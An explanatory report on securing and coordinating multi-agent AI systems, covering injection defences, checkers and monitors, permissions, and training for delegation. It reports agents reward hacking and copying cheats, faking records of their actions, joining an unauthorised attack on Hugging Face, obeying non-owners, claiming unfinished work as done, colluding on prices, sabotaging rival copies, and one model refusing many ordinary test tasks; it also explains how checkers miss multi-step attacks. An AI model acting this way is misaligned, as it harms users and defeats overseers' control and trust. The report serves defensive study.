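Fixed fields work because they leave no room for an instruction. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and an eight-digit number about 27 bits, while a 500-token report could hold a full page of instructions. Adding a field for "other comments" would let instructions through again. Even with strict fields, the shop needs a rule to confirm that the order belongs to the person who sent the email, because a false order number also has the right format.

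### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested these defences on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They ran each model on 949 injection attempts and 97 tasks with no attack.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
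| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack, but GPT-4.1 completed only about a third as many tasks with it as without it. Stronger models lost less performance. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, possibly because the test looked like an attack, but on the other 45 its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

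GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test it lost about 20 percentage points with CaMeL for no measured benefit. This doesn't mean the model is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that a large competition in which attackers could adapt their methods found successful attacks against every leading model it included. The case for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising a new kind of attack.

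On a second test, which involved industrial equipment, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points. Multi-CaMeL, which also protects the boundaries between agents, lowered it by another 3.2 points.

Most of the failures happened because the agents had to plan before reading anything. An ordinary agent that opens a file and discovers it needs another can open that one too, but a CaMeL agent can only take steps already in its program. Sometimes a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones, and the main agent's program continued anyway. Planning ahead is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the most developed version's plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on ordinary tool-using tasks.

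Even with this guarantee, untrusted text can determine which of the planned branches the program takes, and CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets a refund to "approved" and changes this only if the customer's email mentions a missing receipt. If the email doesn't mention one, the value stays "approved" and keeps its trusted tag, even though the email decided the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a mathematical framework that can prove when untrusted text has no such influence.

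### Protecting systems that keep free text

Many designers won't accept these drawbacks and will let agents keep exchanging free text. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences for such systems. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and tried 14 kinds of attack, 50 times each. The agents already had instructions to refuse unauthorised requests. The figures show how often attacks still succeeded by two of the routes tested.

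| Defence | Through tool results | Through messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 43% | 31% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 43% | 2.8% |
| Filters between agents | 9.5% | 31% |
| Tools limited by role | 34% | 31% |
| Monitoring for unusual communication | 38% | 24% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% |

Limiting each agent's tools to its role is the usual form of least privilege. It stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but it did nothing to stop agents from influencing one another through messages. Hijacked agents could still misuse the tools their roles allowed.

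The result for signed messages seems surprisingly good. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a hijacked agent can sign its messages too, so the record of where the content came from may matter more than the signature. These figures are the highest rates among three models from 2024, and the attackers used a fixed set of attacks. Paul and Nandy expect attackers who adapt to the defences to do better.

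### Checkers that never read the attacker's text

Another approach lets the main agent read everything but gives a separate checker a veto over its actions. Google and Anthropic hide untrusted text from their checkers, because an instruction planted in it might otherwise fool both the main agent and the checker.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's web browser splits work between models. One model reads web pages and proposes actions, such as clicking a button. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of each proposed action but none of the page's unfiltered content, and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, the first model gets an explanation and can make a new plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

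The design also limits which websites the agent can use. For a shopping task, it might read recipes on one site and fill a basket on another, but it has no reason to open the user's bank account. A gatekeeper that doesn't read web pages decides which sites are relevant, and whether the agent can only read them or can also click and type. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could click and type as well as read. Ordinary code also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry stolen data.

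Parker gives no error rates for the critic. The critic can also miss some attacks because of its narrow view. For example, a fake review could persuade the agent to buy a worse shirt, and buying a shirt would still match what the user asked for.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar checker in place of most requests for the user's permission. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. If a file tells the agent to upload passwords and the agent tries to, the checker can tell from the user's messages alone that the user never asked for this. Leaving out the agent's explanations stops the agent from talking the checker into a bad decision. As with PolicyGuard, the checker needs the user's messages, because a version that saw only tool calls blocked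 actions that users had plainly requested.

The checker first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and then thinks more carefully about anything it has flagged. In Anthropic's original tests, this had the following error rates:

| | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes, missed out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
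| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user's request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't clearly include permission to overwrite the project's history.

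Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The checker missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, attempted 720 injections against each of several models. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode.

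We can learn little about the checker from this second result, because only 0.09% of the attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models even with auto mode off. Auto mode also scans incoming text for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds any, so the checker wasn't the only extra protection. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a few weeks later, which worked on Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. Each step of the attack looked reasonable by itself, which makes it difficult to catch for a checker that judges one action at a time.

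### Who gave the order?

A main agent's task message takes the place of a user's message in the sub-agent's context. A checker that looked only at the sub-agent's conversation would therefore treat every task as authorised, even if the main agent had invented it or copied it from a malicious web page. So Anthropic checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the checker can still compare it with the user's request.

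Auto mode checks again when the sub-agent finishes, because something the sub-agent read may have hijacked it. This time the checker reviews everything the sub-agent did. If the checker finds a problem, the harness puts a warning at the top of the sub-agent's report but still delivers it. The main agent gets any useful findings, but it also reads any text the attacker got into the report. Multi-CaMeL would keep that text from the main agent's privileged model.

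Agents can be poor judges of who has authority over them. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty researchers try to break a group of agents that had email accounts and almost unrestricted access to their own computers. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners or accepted a false identity. One disabled its owner's email program to protect a secret for someone else. The set-up did not follow the software's security recommendations, and the study looked for possible failures without measuring how common they were. The results are still a good reason not to let agents decide who has authority over them.

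Ordinary code can enforce the rule that a call never creates new authority. If the user has allowed the main agent to refund up to £50, the main agent can't allow a sub-agent to refund £100. The harness can give each sub-agent only the permissions that its caller has and its job needs, so permissions narrow with each call. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), *Progent* works out the smallest set of permissions from the user's request and enforces it on later tool calls. Anthropic says that Claude Code ignores permission settings in sub-agents that come from plugins, so someone else's file can't set its own level of access.

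Narrowing a sub-agent's permissions makes it less dangerous if it is hijacked, but its report still goes to an agent with more permissions. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when a program with fewer rights tricks it into misusing its own, as happened to the main agent in Naik and colleagues' experiment. An agent's permissions should therefore also depend on what it has read. For example, once the shop's main agent has read free text from a stranger's email, the harness could block messages to new addresses until the user approves them.

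### Approval and records

Asking the user before every action may not be the safest choice, because people may approve requests without reading them carefully. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Claude Code's users now approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic tested how carefully people read them by hiding one clearly dangerous command among the requests shown to 1,053 paid testers. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' blocking rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

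The testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode missed, so if either could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. However, paid testers in an artificial project may be less careful than engineers working on their own code. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Chrome is designed to ask the user at a few important moments, such as before making a purchase, sending a message or visiting a banking site. In auto mode, Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or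 twenty in a session.

When something goes wrong, people need to be able to find out which agent did it and on whose instructions. An agent's own account isn't enough, since Shapira and colleagues found that several of their agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes limiting a model to submitting structured requests with its reasons. Ordinary software then checks each request against fixed rules and the real state of the system, and carries it out only if it passes. The software records the request, the reasons, the decision and any resulting action.

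Each record also contains a hash of the previous record. A hash is a short code that changes if the record it was computed from is altered, so an engineer can detect later tampering. The log can't show whether the model's stated reasons were its real ones. He and Yu's prototype blocked every unsafe request in their own test and added a median of 12.4 milliseconds per request. The design covers only actions that go through this software, so an agent with any other way to make changes could avoid both the rules and the log.

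All these controls are easier to apply when one organisation runs every agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation no longer has this control over every agent when its agents work with other organisations' agents. If the shop's agent asks a delivery company's agent about a missing parcel, the shop can't restrict that agent's tools or insist on seeing its log. The shop can still decide what customer information to send, and what its own harness will let the main agent do after reading the reply.

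## When do agents behave worse in a team than alone?

Even without an attacker, a team of agents can settle on a harmful choice that none of its members would have made alone, so a team of safe agents may be unsafe. If this happens often, testing a model by itself is a poor guide to how a main agent and eight sub-agents running on that model will behave together. People can also hide a harmful job by dividing it up. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues note in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that an attacker can combine individually safe models to do what none of them would reliably do alone.

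### Eight coders and a sepsis program

Srinivasan and colleagues asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

No program could both stay within the budget and catch 95% of the septic patients. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. If the program treats n patients, the average cost per patient is $500 + $35n, so the budget allows at most 14 treatments and at least half of the septic patients die. Catching 95% of the septic patients takes at least 27 treatments, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to fall short of each.

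In one version, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a manager agent split the work into eight parts, one for each coder. All nine agents ran on the same model, and the coders couldn't message one another. This setup resembles a main agent with sub-agents, except that eight agents write instead of one.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The order changed in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Stronger models therefore don't always make worse teams, and a team that behaves well on one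 task may behave badly on another.

The teams' programs also saved money, so they weren't worse at everything. But few hospitals would want that trade-off, and the same model mostly avoided it when it worked alone.

### Nobody's job

Psychologists call it "diffusion of responsibility" when several people witness an emergency and each leaves it to someone else to help. To look for something similar among agents, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the records of each run. The model checked whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing septic patients, and tried to fix it.

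Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the problem but left it to another agent, argued that it didn't need fixing, or carried on.

Across the five models, single agents had an average advantage of 24.1 points over teams on the sepsis task. The gap fell to 18.4 points among runs that were alike in whether anyone had tested the program, to 16.8 after also accounting for whether anyone noticed the harm, and to 3.9 after adding whether anyone tried to fix it. Together, these three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

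This is good evidence but not proof of a cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours and didn't assign them. The model that labelled the records was also given the outcome of each run, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which wasn't statistically significant. Teams there noticed harm in 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, so diffusion of responsibility can't be the whole explanation.

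A coding agent that keeps to its own part isn't necessarily misbehaving, since it would also be dangerous for sub-agents to rewrite each other's files whenever they disagreed. But when every agent does this, someone has to be responsible for the work as a whole.

### One agent responsible for safety

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of closing the gap. In one, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain over the original team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison.

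| Design | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead seems to have worked on the sepsis task because one agent had a reason to run the whole program and the authority to repair it. The specification probably made each coder more cautious within its own part, since teams that had one didn't test the program or notice harm more often. These different effects would explain why teams with both did best. On the recommender, though, the lead alone made hardly any difference.

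Having agents review the coders' work didn't reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. In each case, a coder couldn't finish until the reviewer approved its part. The researchers also tried all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

They didn't test why review failed. Reviewers may have missed the harm because they received the work one part at a time, while the harm appeared only when the parts ran together. The checkers that helped coding agents in Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' study examined the finished work instead. Another possibility is that responsibility has to belong to one agent. Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, but this didn't reliably close the gap either.

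They found a similar pattern when agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for clients who wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, as judged by another Claude model. When an independent ethics lead was added, the teams' proposals became more ethical than the single agent's. Other models mostly had a smaller gap between teams and single agents to begin with. All the models were Claude models, so the remedies may not work as well with others.

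Putting one agent in charge may not improve a group's work if that agent's duty is vague. Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game and, in one version of the instructions, made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. These groups' games were about as bad as those from groups without a CEO.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents in a team can also learn bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain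 if they couldn't complete the task honestly.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

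In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a harmless-looking sentence about grading, which weakened an explicit rule by telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without the sentence.

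Among other models, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% with one accepted cheat in the record, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or setting. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

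Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, with nothing labelled. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

### What a rejection leaves behind

Even a good checker may not stop agents from copying cheats, because approval doesn't seem to be their only reason for copying. Vaid tested the effect of approval by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Nearly all agents copied it when it was labelled "accepted". Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, and most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but a rejected cheat still shows them a method that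 works.

In another experiment, a model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because in other experiments between 0% and 44% of agents cheated with an empty record. The experiment with different labels is better evidence that rejecting cheats offers limited protection.

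In a design that relies on a checker, a wrong approval can do more damage than letting one bad result through. Suppose a sub-agent working on the payments program makes the double-charge test pass by treating the test's customer as a special case. If the harness accepts this and adds it to the shared code, the next sub-agent to open the file learns the trick and that it worked. Rejecting the change keeps the trick out of the finished program, but other agents can still learn it if they can read the rejected attempt.

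A harness could remove rejected attempts from the shared record and pass on only the reason for the rejection. Vaid suggests testing this, but hasn't done so yet. He also recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

Warnings in the team chat work best before the record lists a cheat as accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning there about the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already listed it as accepted. A similar note placed in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

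Starting agents with a fresh context may also reduce cheating. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. A new agent that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. Sub-agents normally start with a fresh context and don't see one another's work, so cheating should spread less easily among them than in Vaid's teams, unless they share files or the main agent tells them about the cheat. But all of these experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

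### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but it had left out some safeguards it uses in its products. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of them.

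Agents that were stuck discovered they could leave messages for one another in a service they all used to install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

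The agents had already found a way to work out the flags by cheating. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

A hierarchy formed on the message board without anyone designing it. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. When agents were running out of time, some others persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group useful information. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

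Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. Of 533 agents that were active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

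The agents also learned to fake parts of the record of their own actions. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests, though it may have missed better-hidden cases. A checker that relies on such a record is therefore safe only if the harness keeps the record where agents can't alter it.

METR's account has limits. Three people had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report.

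Nobody had given these agents a shared task or a main agent, so the incident can't show how often ordinary sub-agents misbehave. But it does show that instructions and separate contexts don't guarantee isolation when agents share a service they can write to. OpenAI suspects that the models learned to cooperate in training tasks that allowed teamwork, then kept doing so in tasks that didn't.

OpenAI also thinks its existing safeguards would have helped. Its monitors, which read models' reasoning, weren't running on these tests, but OpenAI later found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In another test, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them when run with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions.

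### Everyone has the same idea

Agents can get in each other's way without breaking any rule. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which causes problems beyond the shared errors that weaken groups of checkers. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on the fantasy game, 18 gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no good way to coordinate. They all tried to get ahead by sending requests constantly. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

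Similar agents can also cooperate when they shouldn't. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without one, by watching the public listings.

A main agent that starts 20 sub-agents with nearly identical messages could cause the first kind of problem by accident, for example if they all query the same website at once. The main agent can reduce this risk by giving each sub-agent a different part of the job, and the harness can limit their total number of requests.

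### Three agents with three different orders

Conflicting instructions caused more serious trouble. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as another copy's.

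How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, often after the agents worked out that they had different orders. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or didn't end at all. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability didn't always make agents more peaceful.

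Even when agents settle a conflict among themselves, they can leave the user out of the decision. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran the program fastest, and the losers gave up the job they had been told to do. This was a sensible way to end the conflict, but the people who gave the instructions should have chosen the language.

A single-writer design avoids this conflict because only one agent can change the program. If a main agent uses several writers, it can tell each one what the others are doing, and the harness can prevent them from changing one another's access. The writers also need a way to report conflicts so that the main agent or the user can settle them.

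### When bad behaviour doesn't spread

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found that the spread of bad ideas was easier to limit than Vaid's results might suggest. They had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them instructions to spread an idea, such as a love of whales or the belief that AI should dominate people. They used another model to improve these instructions over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. An agent counted as converted only if it promoted the idea in its own memory file.

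Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI dominance, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 did not. Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

The layout of the team also mattered. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which could then contact the rest, the idea rarely got past that second agent. A sub-agent that reports only to a main agent is in a similar position. However, the researchers had developed the messages for teams in which every agent could contact every other, so messages designed for this layout might spread better.

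These results are consistent with Vaid's if agents resist distractions better than shortcuts. A campaign about whales doesn't help an agent write code, but a teammate's cheat solves the problem it's stuck on. The warnings also came at different times. Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents had theirs from the start, while the warnings that failed in Vaid's experiments came after the system had accepted a cheat. But Vaid's agents also had a rule against cheating from the start, so a standing instruction isn't always enough.

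Very large teams can also do useful work under strict controls. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a new formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. People supplied the theorem and 59 intermediate statements, and the lead agent divided the work.

Each agent ran on its own virtual machine without internet access. It could reach the team's shared code and database only through a gateway, which also carried its requests to the model. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. We can't tell from one run with all these controls in place how much each contributed.

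The task also made cheating harder than in Vaid's experiments. A grader checked each proof submitted to the shared code, and the proofs were in Lean, where a false step normally fails, so a helper that tried to cheat would have had trouble getting its work accepted. The 1,000 agents shared a database of notes and finished work, so a trick could have spread quickly, but the others would have had no accepted cheat to copy.

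## Can agents be trained to delegate and check well?

Designers usually tell an agent in its instructions when to call for help. This works for rules that are easy to state, such as always asking about a merge conflict (clashing sets of changes to the same program). More often the agent has to judge whether it needs help, what the helper should know and how far to trust the reply. Instructions can't give a model judgment it lacks, so some companies now train models in these skills.

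### The smart friend

In Cognition's "smart friend" design, a cheaper model consults a stronger one. Cognition first paired SWE-1.5, its own model from October 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yan reports that consulting closed only a small part of the gap between them, because SWE-1.5 was a poor judge of when to ask and what to ask.

More commonly, a strong model hands simpler jobs to weaker ones. When a weaker model calls a stronger one for help instead, it has to recognise that a problem is beyond it, which can take some of the same skill as solving it. Suppose the weaker model can solve 60 of 100 tasks alone, and the stronger one could solve 20 of the other 40. If the weaker model calls the stronger one on half of those 20, and explains the problem well enough half of the time, the pair solves 65. At the same rates, a stronger model that could solve all 40 would raise the total only to 70.

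Cognition's remedies rely less on the weaker model's judgment. The harness can encourage the weaker model to call the stronger one at least once per task, so that the stronger model can look for difficulties the weaker one has missed. The stronger model can also give advice that the weaker one didn't request. SWE-1.6, a later model that scores about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench, does better in the main role, but Yan says it still isn't good enough.

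The design worked better between Claude and GPT models because neither was much weaker than the other. The main agent mostly had to decide which model was better at a part of the job, such as debugging, interpreting images or writing tests. A wrong choice probably does less harm here, since either model can do a reasonable job alone.

Yan thinks the remaining problems come from training. Cognition's manager agents gave overly detailed instructions because they had learned to delegate on small jobs. Sub-agents rarely tell their manager about discoveries that other sub-agents need, because nothing in their training required it.

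### How Kimi K2.5 learned to use sub-agents

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average.

When several agents work on a task, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed to the result. A team can reach the right answer even if one sub-agent did bad work, or fail even if most of them did well. If training rewards every agent for the team's result, it will reinforce some bad work and discourage some good work.

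*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot, describes how Moonshot avoided this problem by training only the main agent. The sub-agents run on earlier versions of the model, which stay fixed during training. The main agent receives their reports as input to respond to, like a web page or a program's output. To save computation, Moonshot started with small sub-agents and later moved to larger ones.

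The main agent's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, scores the final result. On its own it can lead to what Moonshot calls "serial collapse", in which the main agent ends up doing everything itself. This can happen because an agent that hasn't yet learned to delegate may score better alone, so it never gets enough practice delegating. The first part, r_parallel, therefore rewards the main agent for starting sub-agents.

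But an agent could earn that reward by starting lots of sub-agents with pointless jobs. The second part, r_finish, guards against this by rewarding the share of sub-agents' jobs that get finished. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

Moonshot also limits the number of "critical steps" rather than total steps. In each stage, these are the main agent's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

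critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

Suppose the main agent takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 steps, the main agent's 1 plus the longest sub-agent's 30. Adding a fourth sub-agent lowers this count only if it shortens the 30-step job. If the main agent divides the same 52 steps more evenly, as 17, 17 and 18, the count falls to 19. The training tasks, such as searching many independent sources or reading very long documents, were hard for one agent to finish within the limit. The task messages didn't include an instruction to delegate.

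As training went on, the main agent used more sub-agents in parallel and its accuracy on the training tasks rose. The table compares the trained swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent.

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many items, F1 score) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large parallel tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

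On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, Moonshot also tested a single agent that cleared its history whenever its context window filled up. That agent scored 74.9%, which cuts the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Most of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp may have come from avoiding an overfull context window, which a single agent can do more simply.

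These comparisons also don't separate the effect of training the main agent from the effect of having sub-agents. Critical steps count only the slowest sub-agent, so a swarm can meet the limit while doing far more total work than a single agent would.

The reward leaves a safety gap because the main agent gains from catching a sub-agent's false report only if the report would have spoiled the final result. The reward also doesn't change the sub-agents' own habits, such as hiding that they didn't read some files.

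### Later systems, and training the helper instead

Moonshot's next version, K2.6, can run up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, up from 100 and 1,500 in K2.5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed research and public systems up to early May 2026 and found Kimi to be the clearest public example of a trained main agent. Public material on Codex and Claude Code showed how they use sub-agents, but not whether their models had been trained to do so. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it trains its frontier models to start sub-agents and exchange information with them through a collaboration tool.

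Zhang divides the main agent's job into deciding when to start a sub-agent, which one to use, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. None of the 84 works in the survey trained the decision to stop, and only one estimated how much an individual message contributed to the result. Researchers have therefore done little to train agents directly in what to pass on, although lost information is one of the main ways these systems fail.

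Other researchers keep the main agent fixed and train the helper. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a search sub-agent whose reward depends on how much its documents help the main agent:

reward = accuracy with the sub-agent's documents − accuracy with documents from a simple search

If the main agent answers 50% of questions correctly after a simple search and 65% with the sub-agent's documents, the sub-agent's average reward is 0.15. Subtracting the simple-search score means the sub-agent earns nothing for questions the main agent would have answered correctly anyway. This reward comes closer to training the sub-agent to provide what the main agent needs, but it still can't train the main agent to ask a better question.

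### From convincing answers to honest criticism

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI used prover-verifier games to make a model's work easier to check. A strong model, the prover, solved school math problems, and a weaker one, the verifier, learned to judge whether the solutions were right. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with right solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. So the same kind of training can make work easier to check or errors harder to see, depending on what earns the reward.

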